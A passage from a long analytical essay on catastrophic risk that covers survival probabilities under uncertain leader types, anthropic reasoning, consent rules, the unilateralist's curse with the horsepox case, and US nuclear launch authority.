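This is because two equally dangerous leaders will occasionally both act in the same year, and the second attack makes no difference because the first has already ended civilisation. When only one leader is dangerous, this overlap cannot occur. In *Bernoulli Trials, Poisson Trials, Surprising Variances, and Jensen's Inequality*, Nedelman and Wallenius (1986) discuss a closely related result that they say has surprised many authors. For a given average probability, the number of successes in a set of independent trials varies most when every trial has the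 same probability.

By the same mathematics, lasting differences between animals make extinction less likely, because a species dies out only if every animal dies. Fox and Kendall (2002), in *Demographic Stochasticity and the Variance Reduction Effect*, concluded that almost all studies of whether animal populations will survive overestimate the risk of extinction for this reason. They found that systematic differences between individuals produce the effect and random variation doesn't. Lasting differences between decision-makers instead raise the risk to civilisation, because a single attack is enough to end it.

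Sotos's claim fails when people have lasting types that nobody knows. Suppose that each of the two leaders independently has a 50 percent chance of being harmless and a 50 percent chance of carrying a 2 percent risk every year. Each leader's average risk is still 1 percent. There are three possibilities:

- Both leaders are harmless, which has a probability of one quarter, and civilisation is certain to survive.
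- One leader is dangerous, which has a probability of one half, and civilisation has a 36.4 percent chance of surviving 50 years.
- Both leaders are dangerous, which has a probability of one quarter, and the chance of surviving is 13.3 percent.

The overall chance of survival is therefore 46.5 percent, well above the 36.6 percent for two leaders who each carry a 1 percent risk. Sotos considers only the case where exactly one leader is dangerous and leaves out the chance that neither is.

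A leader with an annual risk of p refrains for y years with probability (1 − p)^y. For any period longer than a year, the graph of this probability against p curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the average probability is at least as high as the probability at the average p. In the example, one leader's average chance of refraining for 50 years is 68.2 percent, compared with 60.5 percent for a leader whose risk is known to be 1 percent. Over a single year the graph is a straight line, so uncertainty about types makes no difference.

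Sotos's extreme example also changes if each person's type is fixed but unknown. Suppose that 100 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of being certain to act. Civilisation then has a 36.6 percent chance of surviving the first year. If it survives, none of the 100 is dangerous, so they will never put it at risk. If each person instead had a fresh 1 percent chance of acting every year, civilisation would have the same chance of surviving the first year but practically no chance of surviving 50 years.

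The leaders' types may not be independent either. If the two leaders belonged to the same political movement, they might both be harmless or both be dangerous. The chance of surviving 50 years would then rise to 56.6 percent, because dangerous leaders would more often be paired with each other.

Engineers face a similar choice of method when they predict hard drive failures. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) distinguishes two situations. If several independent faults threaten the same drive, the analyst multiplies the chances of surviving each one. If the drive belongs to one of several groups with different reliability, the analyst averages the groups' chances of survival. For a world with several armed leaders of unknown type, the analyst averages over each leader's possible types and then, if the types are independent, multiplies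 the results.

### What an analyst can learn from quiet years

If a leader's type is unknown, every year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the leader is safe. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes the same pattern among released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. Each prisoner might be reforming gradually, or there could be two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, whose risks never change. In that case, the incorrigible reoffend sooner, so the reformed make up a growing share of those still free.

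In one numerical example, 80 percent of a population has a constant annual risk of 6 percent and the rest a constant 1 percent. The overall risk starts at 5 percent and would fall to about 1.4 percent after 75 years, although no individual has become safer.

Learning can be slow when the possible types are similar. *Hazard and Survival* describes a tumour that is equally likely to have a 1 percent or a 3 percent chance of progressing each year. The estimated annual chance starts at 2 percent and falls only to 1.96 percent after four years without progression. It falls because the doctor has slightly more information about which kind of tumour it is, not because the tumour has changed.

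An analyst who has no particular types in mind can use a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Starting with Beta(1,99) is like having already seen one catastrophe and 99 quiet years, so the initial estimate of the leader's lasting annual risk is 1/100. Each quiet year adds one to the second number. After 50 quiet years the distribution is Beta(1,149) and the estimate is 1/150, or about 0.67 percent.

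The probability of surviving n years under this distribution is 99/(99 + n). For 50 years it is 66.4 percent, compared with 60.5 percent under fresh chance, and for 100 years it is 49.7 percent, compared with 36.6 percent. These gaps are far smaller than the one in the table, where a dangerous leader acts at once, so one year without a catastrophe shows that the leader is not dangerous.

Nearly the same formula appears in research on why people and animals prefer immediate rewards to delayed ones. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, starts from the risk that a promised reward never arrives. If this risk has a known, constant rate, the value of the reward should fall exponentially with the delay, as 0.99^n does. But people in experiments behave as if the rate fell as the delay grew. Uncertainty about the rate can explain this. *A Computational Analysis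 of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives Sozou's result as

∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

where λ is a possible rate, f(λ) is the probability density of that rate, t is the delay and the integral runs over all possible rates. The equation holds if f is an exponential distribution with an average of k. The survival formula 99/(99 + n) has the same shape, with k equal to 1/99.

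*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to nuclear war. If the annual risk is known to be 5 percent, the chance of avoiding war for 100 years is only 0.6 percent. If 5 percent is an initial estimate that falls with each year that passes without war, the chance is 17 percent. The post uses a high figure to make the difference easy to see. With inputs its author considers more realistic, the probability of nuclear war within a century falls from 76 percent to 57 percent. Many long-range forecasts may therefore be too high.

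If the unknown risk belongs to the leader and the successor's type is independent of the predecessor's, what the analyst learned about the old leader doesn't apply to the new one, so the estimate returns from 1/150 to 1/100 when the successor takes office. With a new leader every five years, the chance of surviving 50 years is (99/104)^10, or 61.1 percent, almost the same as under fresh chance.

If the unknown risk belongs to the institution, the estimate stays at 1/150. Fifty years without a serious false alarm are evidence about the warning system no matter who is in office, at least until somebody replaces it. Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. A long run of harmless presidents is weak evidence about the next one's character, but it is some evidence that the country's parties don't often choose dangerous candidates.

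Statisticians allow for hidden differences of this kind with frailty models, which multiply each individual's risk by an unknown number that is higher for more vulnerable individuals. *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) argues that such models mainly correct population estimates and don't identify each individual's type. The models also cannot represent differences in timing, because each individual has only one number. A leader who is safe for ten years and then becomes dangerous through illness would not fit the model, and the safe years would be falsely reassuring.

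### The histories that nobody observes

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is misleadingly reassuring, because nobody is left to study a record that ended in human extinction. In their example, a volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Only one in eleven of the histories with survivors contains the eruption, so survivors would underestimate its probability by a factor of 5.5. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on the past.

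They were writing mainly about natural disasters, but others have applied the argument to nuclear war. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* quotes the claim that surviving the Cold War is evidence of nothing, since anyone alive to ask must live in a world that survived. The post rejects this claim and argues that it is inconsistent with both main theories of how to reason from one's own existence.

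Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors tend to find fewer past eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But long survival is also more likely if the true rate is low. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the true rate, provided the record is long enough.

He illustrates this with a Martian who watches the Earth and would have existed whether or not humanity survived. She can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same facts about the Earth's history should draw the same conclusion, even though the human could not have observed a history in which humanity died out.

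Thomas's argument is more convincing, because the strength of evidence depends on how likely it was under each hypothesis. A leader with a 20 percent annual risk of catastrophe would have had about a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting through 50 years without one, while a leader with a 0.1 percent risk would have had a 95 percent chance. Going 50 years without a catastrophe is therefore strong evidence that the leader is the safer kind, even though nobody would have been alive to record the other outcome.

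Years without a catastrophe are much weaker evidence about dangers that have not yet arisen. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* distinguishes a state risk, which lasts as long as a situation does, from a step risk, which comes with a particular transition, and puts advanced AI in the second category. If most of the danger comes when companies first deploy such systems, the years before deployment provide little evidence about it.

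### When a few reckless leaders carry most of the risk

An average can hide the few people who account for most of it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 5 percent of leaders are reckless and have a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe during a term in office. The other 95 percent have a risk of 0.1 percent. The average risk per term is

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.01095,

or 1.095 percent. This is about eleven times the ordinary leader's risk, and 91 percent of it comes from the reckless minority. No leader in the example actually has a risk near 1 percent. An analyst who studied a typical leader would underestimate the danger badly, while one who applied the average to a leader known to be reckless would be wrong by a factor of 18.

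One quiet term lowers the probability that the leader is reckless only from 5 percent to 4 percent, because 80 percent of reckless leaders' terms are also quiet. After five quiet terms under the same leader, that probability is 1.7 percent and the risk for the next term is 0.44 percent.

The benefit of turnover depends on whether it removes dangerous leaders more often than safe ones. With these numbers, the chance of surviving ten terms is 94.6 percent under one leader. It falls to 89.6 percent if countries replace their leaders every term regardless of whether they are reckless, since each change brings another 5 percent chance of a reckless one. But it rises to 98.0 percent if ordinary leaders stay in office throughout, while colleagues or voters recognise a reckless leader after one term and install an ordinary one, who then stays. Long rule is also riskier if years in power make leaders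 more reckless.

### Why the shares don't add up to 100 percent

One way to estimate how much of the 1.095 percent comes from character and how much from institutions is to change each while holding the other fixed.

Suppose a new rule requires a second person's consent, and this person would block 90 percent of catastrophic orders whoever the leader was. The risk falls by 90 percent, to 0.1095 percent. Now suppose there is no such rule, but better screening halves the proportion of reckless leaders from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. The risk falls by about 45 percent, to 0.5975 percent.

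The two cuts total 135 percent because they overlap, as do the shares of the three officers who must all agree. Screening would also have prevented many of the orders that the second person would block.

Chance adds a third factor. Suppose that leaders consider such orders only in a crisis, and that crises occur in 40 percent of terms. If reckless leaders give the order in half of their crises and ordinary leaders in one crisis out of 400, the rates per term are still 20 percent and 0.1 percent. Preventing every crisis would eliminate the risk. Replacing every reckless leader with an ordinary one would cut it by 91 percent, and the consent rule would cut it by 90 percent. Because each measure alone removes most of the risk, the success of one does not show that the other causes were minor.

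The effect of each measure also depends on which comes first. Screening that halves the proportion of reckless leaders removes about 0.5 percentage points of risk if a government introduces it before the consent rule, but only about 0.05 if it comes after. The two measures together remove the same total in either order.

An analyst could average the results from the two orders to get shares that add up to the joint reduction, about 74 percent for consent and about 26 percent for screening. But this split is a convention and would not predict the effect of introducing either measure alone.

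The consent rule makes the risk 10 times smaller and the screening makes it about 1.8 times smaller, so together they make it about 18 times smaller. The factors can be multiplied in either order, as long as the second person is equally likely to block a reckless leader and an ordinary one.

### What happens if the leader picks the second person

That condition is unlikely to hold if leaders choose who must consent. An ordinary leader might choose someone independent, but a reckless one has reason to choose someone obedient. Suppose that the ordinary leader's choice still blocks 90 percent of catastrophic orders, while the reckless leader's choice blocks only 10 percent. The risk per term is then

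0.05 × 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.009095,

or about 0.91 percent. The consent rule now cuts the original risk by only 17 percent instead of 90 percent. If the reckless leader's choice blocked half of the orders, the cut would be 53 percent, and if that person never refused, it would be 8 percent. The rule's value depends almost entirely on how well it works against reckless leaders, because they account for 91 percent of the risk.

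The power to dismiss people weakens the rule in a similar way. Suppose each candidate for the post would independently refuse 90 percent of the time, but the leader can replace anyone who refuses and ask the next person. With three attempts, the probability that everyone refuses is 0.9^3, or about 73 percent.

A second person can also become less independent over time without anybody noticing. Vaupel and Yashin analyse a machine that keeps running as long as either of two parts works. At first its failure rate is close to zero, because both parts would have to fail almost together. Later, one part has probably failed already, and the machine's failure rate can rise above that of its more reliable part. An official who has gradually become unwilling to refuse is like the failed part, because nothing visible happens until a leader gives the order. Years without an incident are therefore less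 reassuring than they seem, because the safeguard may have been weakening throughout.

Vaupel and Yashin's calculation assumes that the two parts fail independently. They warn that this may be unrealistic for members of a family, who can die of a common cause. A leader who appoints the second person also creates a common cause of failure. Letting a legislature make the appointment could help, though less if the leader's party controls the legislature.

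Screening is also more valuable when the leader can influence the appointment. When the second person is independent, halving the proportion of reckless leaders removes about 0.05 percentage points of the remaining risk. When a reckless leader can choose someone who blocks 10 percent of orders, the same screening removes about 0.45 percentage points.

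## Can a well-meaning person's decision cause a catastrophe?

Screening out reckless and malicious people would still leave well-meaning people who misjudge the consequences of their actions. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England because he thought a few could do little harm and would remind settlers of home. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not, so the outcome depended on the person who had the most favorable view of the idea.

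*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the rabbits to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When several people share a goal and any of them can act alone, the person who most overestimates an action's value in effect decides for everyone.

### Why the most optimistic person decides

Suppose N people are considering the same action, and each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm. Its true value is V, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate is V plus an independent error. If V is negative, a person acts wrongly when the error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. Call the chance of this p. By the same arithmetic as for Torres's 500 button-holders, the chance that at least one of the N people acts is

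P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the paper's example, V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error is about as large as the harm. One person then acts wrongly 15.9 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person acts wrongly is 29 percent with two people, about 50 percent with four, and 82 percent with ten.

Nobody in this model is selfish or has estimates biased towards action. The average of four estimates is still about −1, but the highest is, on average, about zero. As the group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, but its highest estimate becomes more misleading. When anyone can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether someone acts.

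The result depends heavily on how bad the action is compared with the size of people's errors. If V were −3, one person would act wrongly only about once in 740 cases, and it would take a group of about 500 for the chance that someone acts wrongly to reach one half. The curse is therefore a poor explanation of how a small group could do something obviously disastrous, but it is more worrying when the harm is hard to judge. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes this point about unlikely but extreme disasters. There is little data on them, so estimates rest mostly on models, and people reach very different conclusions.

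### Sharing information, holding back and deferring

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, but only enough that the group no longer acts too often. They could share their information, demand stronger evidence before acting, or leave the decision to a group or institution.

People can demand stronger evidence without talking to each other. Suppose each person acts only if their estimate is above a threshold T. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier draft, choose the T that gives the highest expected value, which is equivalent to maximising

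∫ V f(V) [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV.

Here f(V) is the probability density of the action's true value before anyone has studied it, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person acts. If V has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two and about 1 for four. The threshold rises with the number of people because one person's choice matters only if everyone else has held back, which is evidence that the action is harmful.

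The table shows several rules applied to four people. The true value is −1 for the harmful action and +1 for the beneficial one.

| Rule | Harmful action goes ahead | Beneficial action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone acts if their estimate is above 0 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Anyone acts if their estimate is above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| At least three must agree | 1.4% | 88% |
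| All four must agree | 0.06% | 50% |
| The group averages its estimates | 2% | 98% |

Averaging works best overall, but it isn't always possible. Scientists who have made the same discovery may not know about each other, and telling colleagues about a dangerous finding may be the act in dispute. People can also share everything they know and still disagree.

Giving the decision to one person removes the unilateralist's curse, but that person can still make mistakes. The person could be anyone, and Bostrom and colleagues use the tallest member of the group as an example. Sole authority over nuclear weapons has the same advantage and drawback.

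Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates harmful actions, but it also blocks half of the beneficial ones. The most pessimistic person then decides, which is the same curse in reverse. That trade-off is worth accepting for a nuclear strike, but it could be disastrous if the group had to agree on an urgent defence against a pandemic.

Institutions can also impose restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Deferring to the law works less well across countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an experiment is also the most likely to permit it.

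### Do people correct for the curse?

Fully rational people would not act merely because their own estimate was positive. Suppose 15 scientists have each found the same dangerous result and must decide separately whether to publish it. Publication is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, the harm would be as large as the benefit, and each scientist has a 75 percent chance of judging correctly. If publication is harmful and they all follow their own judgement, there is a 98.7 percent chance that at least one of them will publish.

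A scientist who favours publication can reason that their choice matters only if the other 14 stay silent, which would suggest that they all thought publication harmful. That is a good reason to stay silent too. But if everybody always stayed silent, nobody could infer anything from the others' silence, and each scientist who favours publication would have a reason to publish again. In the stable solution, each scientist who favours publication publishes about 15 percent of the time.

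This lowers the chance of harmful publication to about 43 percent, but it also leaves a beneficial result unpublished about 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would make either mistake less than 2 percent of the time. Rationality therefore weakens the curse a good deal, but talking to each other works much better.

Real people correct for it much less. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some experiments presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges. Others were games in which members of the public could win money. In every case, the participants shared a goal but had different information about whether an action would further it.

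People in the experiments often acted when their own information suggested only a small expected benefit, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to do something that looked worthwhile. The tendency to act was usually stronger, and the groups acted too often, except when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

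In one of the games, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member chooses B. Each player receives a private signal pointing to one of the boxes and is told its strength, which is the chance, between 51 and 100 percent, that the signal is correct. Each player must decide how strong a signal for B has to be before they will impose B on the group.

For two players, the rational threshold is about 67 percent. A signal of that strength, on its own, makes B twice as likely as A. But a partner who uses the same threshold is half as likely to stay silent if the prize is in B as if it is in A. The partner's silence therefore cancels the signal, leaving the two boxes equally likely. The same reasoning gives a threshold of about 74 percent for three players and 96 percent for 40.

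Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of this game based on the experimental data, sets the average player's threshold at 75.8 percent in a group of three. Players become hardly any more cautious when more people can act. The threshold rises by only 0.025 percentage points for each extra member, so players in a group of 40 still act on signals of about 77 percent. They become somewhat more cautious when more is at stake, as raising the prize from one cent to one dollar adds 4.4 points to the threshold.

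The average threshold is about right for three players, and too cautious for pairs if their average is the same. If everybody in a group of 40 used it, the group would impose B about 89 percent of the time when the prize was in A, compared with about 6 percent at the rational threshold. The games are artificial and the prizes tiny, but they show that people can do well in a small group and badly in a large one without changing how they decide.

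Auction experiments have found the same mistake. Economists call it the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the object is worth. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers bid for an object whose value only the seller knew. A seller is more willing to accept a bid when the object is worth less, so acceptance is a sign of low value. Buyers bid 3.78 on average, while fully rational buyers would have bid about 3. In a version where overlooking this sign would not affect the best bid, buyers bid 2.03, close to the predicted 2. This suggests that people can calculate a sensible bid but overlook what they could learn from other people's choices.

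### The horsepox experiment

Lewis and colleagues cite the synthesis of horsepox as a real case in which one team imposed a risk that others might have refused. Horsepox does not infect humans, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. A vaccination campaign eliminated smallpox by 1980, and hardly anyone is now immune. Official stocks of smallpox virus remain in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and a World Health Organization (WHO) committee must approve any research on them.

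David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, belonged to that committee. By the summer of 2016, he and his colleague Ryan Noyce had made infectious horsepox from synthetic DNA, with funding from Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans told the WHO committee about the work in November, in a presentation that was not on the original agenda. Drew Endy, a new member, called it "a unilateral act" in an interview for NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018).

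Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, reply that they followed the rules. They had the approvals their university required, sought legal advice, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper before publication. Evans had also told a WHO working group in 2015 that he was discussing a possible contract with a company interested in making a pox virus. But telling the group this was not the same as asking for permission, and Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, points out that nobody sought the WHO committee's approval. He adds that ordinary safety reviews protect laboratory workers and their neighbours, whereas the main danger here was that publication would make smallpox easier to create.

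The team may not have needed to synthesise the virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held a natural sample, and Evans told NPR that the agency would have supplied it for research. But he feared that forgotten restrictions on the sample might prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. The head of Tonix said he had not known that the sample was available, and would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had. A short conversation between him and Evans might have prevented the experiment.

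The decision to publish followed the pattern of the curse more closely. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. At least one of the two mentioned biosecurity concerns. Inglesby notes that such a paper needs only one willing journal to be published, however many refuse it.

*PLOS One*'s committee for risky research discussed the paper for a couple of weeks, but its chairman was a poxvirus specialist who knew Evans well, and the committee did not consult outside security experts. Deciding as a group gives little protection if the members are likely to make the same mistake.

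Experts disagree about how much harm the publication did. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, sees no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning, though he edited the paper for *PLOS One* and so was partly defending his own decision. Noyce and Evans say the work still requires advanced training and facilities that few people have. Endy, who had no stake in the paper, said it contained techniques nobody had used before. The benefits are also doubtful, as Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, finds the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker.

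Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. It was at most a partial one, because the model applies to people who want the same thing and differ only in their estimates, whereas Tonix stood to gain a government voucher that it could potentially have sold for hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans says he gained nothing personally from the vaccine, although he was a consultant for the company. Better information might have changed his mind about the danger, but the company would still have had a financial reason to go ahead.

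The controversy did not last. In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) complained in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice.

### When people make the same mistakes

Scientists often share training, data and assumptions, so their errors are probably correlated. If four people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful action is about 37 percent, compared with 50 percent if their errors are independent. If their errors are identical, the chance is 16 percent, the same as for one person.

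Correlated errors also weaken the remedies. Averaging four estimates lets the harmful action through 2 percent of the time when errors are independent, but 10 percent of the time when their correlation is 0.5. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the extreme example of a population in which 90 percent take their opinion from one guru. The majority view is then one person's view, and agreement among the other 10 percent, who follow many different gurus, may be better evidence. The commenter recommends that people form their opinions independently but act together.

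### Were the lone dissenters right?

The post itself argues that acting alone has usually been good for the world. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It adds that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas already discourage dissent, so a further rule against it would slow progress. *Against Multilateralism* (srconstantin, 2019) makes a similar case for gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population. Releasing them against the mosquitoes that carry malaria might end the disease far faster than years of aid. Bostrom and colleagues use gene drives as an example of the curse, because a single release could have unwanted effects on everyone.

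Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, and most of the other people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. One reply is that people may remember the times when acting alone succeeded more easily than the times when it failed. Another is that Ellsberg might have won an imaginary vote of officials and the public. The officials also had their own reasons for secrecy, so his case doesn't fit a model in which everyone shares a goal.

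The unilateralist's curse may have been useful in the past, if people were otherwise too deferential. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this is less true of modern science, which rewards originality. More importantly, few celebrated dissenters could have done irreversible harm worldwide. Semmelweis could have been wrong about handwashing without endangering civilisation, so his success is little guide to whether one laboratory should release a self-spreading organism.

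Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a warning of American missiles in 1983, is a harder case because following procedure would have meant passing the warning on. But his choice was less likely to lead to an irreversible strike, so his example supports caution about catastrophic actions more than it supports acting alone.

Armstrong thinks that institutions already control the curse in many fields. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to detect the danger. The curse matters most where there is no later check, as with new or poorly regulated technologies. With this sensible limit, the principle doesn't apply to most of the dissent that its critics want to protect.

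### Accepting a risk that everyone shares

Some people judge the risk correctly and accept it, like the laboratory head who knowingly approves a dangerous experiment. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) explains why such a person need not be malicious or indifferent to humanity. Almost all the harm from extinction falls on other people, while the benefit of taking the risk may go mainly to the person who decides.

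In one of its examples, a developer must either deploy a large AI model or cancel the project. The developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this model is the one that endangers humanity, but cancelling would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their career. A 1 percent chance of losing that future therefore matters less to them than losing 10 percent of their career's value. Cancelling would do more damage than that, so they deploy.

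A gamble that seems reasonable for one person can look very different when everyone's losses count. Many people would think it reasonable to accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying in exchange for a large fortune. If the risk is instead a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, the person's own risk and reward are the same, but the expected loss is about 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today, even before counting future generations.

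The temptation to take a risk grows if someone else seems likely to take it anyway. A developer who thinks a rival has a 90 percent chance of causing the same disaster may count only a tenth of the danger as their own. If every developer reasons like this, each can feel almost blameless while the total risk stays high.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar problem in 1939, when he realised that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

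The AI Impacts argument is theoretical and doesn't show how many people would make this trade. It is strongest when the danger is decades away, since a person who expects the disaster to kill them next year has much more to lose. Where it applies, sharing information is not enough, and society has to change the incentives or take the decision away from the person who benefits.

### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

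In 1942, before they had built an atomic bomb, American physicists had to consider whether one could endanger the whole world. At a meeting in Berkeley led by Robert Oppenheimer, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the Earth. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was practically impossible. Oppenheimer nevertheless took the question to Arthur Compton, the physicist then in charge of the research.

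Compton described his conversation with Oppenheimer in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. They agreed that the calculations should continue, and that nobody should build the bomb unless they firmly concluded that it could not explode the air or the sea. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, so he rejected the argument that fear of a German bomb justified taking the chance.

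The novelist Pearl Buck gave a different version in 1959, after interviewing Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. The world population was about 2.3 billion, so a risk of three in a million would have meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, again without counting future generations.

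The memoir is better evidence of Compton's rule because it is his own account, although he wrote it more than a decade later. Bethe rejected Buck's version in 1976 and insisted there had never been any chance of igniting the atmosphere. The physicists' main written analysis, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, a year after the first nuclear test. It gives no such probability. It concludes that the burning region would always lose more energy through radiation than the reactions produced, though it also recommends further work.

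In both versions, a few scientists inside a secret project judged a risk to everyone on Earth, and one of them decided how much risk was acceptable. The public had no say, and neither version describes an elected leader making that decision. If several projects each set their own limit, the project willing to accept the most risk would determine the danger for everyone.

If Bethe was right, the true chance of ignition was zero, and a figure of three in a million could only have described uncertainty about the physics. Even then, it would have been far too precise, because the chance of an important mistake in a new calculation is much higher than that. In 1954, for example, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost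 nothing.

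## How do estimates of nuclear war treat the leader who can order it?

Before the first nuclear test, a few scientists decided how much risk everyone else would bear. The decision to use nuclear weapons now belongs mostly to heads of government, and in the United States to the president alone.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the order to bomb Hiroshima to a directive that General Leslie Groves wrote in July 1945. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. There is little sign that President Truman took part in issuing it, though he could have stopped the bombing. Knight-Boyle, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, thinks Truman was left out of much of the planning and that this was probably a major reason he took control of the weapons that August. The National Security Council made the president's sole authority official policy in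 1948.

### How an American order reaches the crews

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. In the first case, satellites detect apparent missile launches, and officers at the warning centres compare the data with radar and intelligence. If they are confident enough, they bring the president into an emergency conference with senior advisers. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten of those minutes to decide.

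The president can choose a prepared strike plan, ask for a different one if there is time, or wait. To give an order, he proves his identity to a military command centre, which sends an encoded message to the crews. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

| Step | What it verifies | Can it stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning centres assess the data | Whether an attack is under way | Yes, by dismissing a false alarm |
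| Advisers join the conference | Whether the president understands the situation | Only by persuasion |
| The command centre checks identity | Whether the caller is the president | Only if the caller is an impostor |
| Senior officers receive the order | Whether it is lawful | Yes, if they judge it illegal and refuse |
| Crews receive the message | Whether it is authentic | Hardly ever, if it is genuine |

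Most of these checks protect against a fake order or a false alarm, and none requires anyone to agree that the strike is wise. Officers must disobey an illegal order, but refusing a lawful one is a crime punishable by death in wartime. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexplained order should ask for more information rather than refuse. He finds it implausible, though possible, that senior officers would simply carry out an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to a changed order more often than to a refusal.

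The crews have much less information for judging the order, because they would not know why the president had given it. A squadron's land-based missiles would launch even if three of its five crews refused.

The legal check is also weaker during a war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggests that killing 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if the strike demonstrably saved 170 million Americans. He isn't very worried about a president who orders a nuclear strike for no reason, but he sees little protection against one who behaves erratically in wartime.

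Officials have occasionally tried to add their own check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to consult him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order. General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, asked to be consulted in the same way near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates would not have had to obey Schlesinger or Milley.

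### Russia and Britain

Russia's published policy also gives the decision to the president. Analysts believe the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have briefcases like the one Yeltsin said he used in 1995. Outsiders don't know whether one of these two officials must take part before an order can go through.

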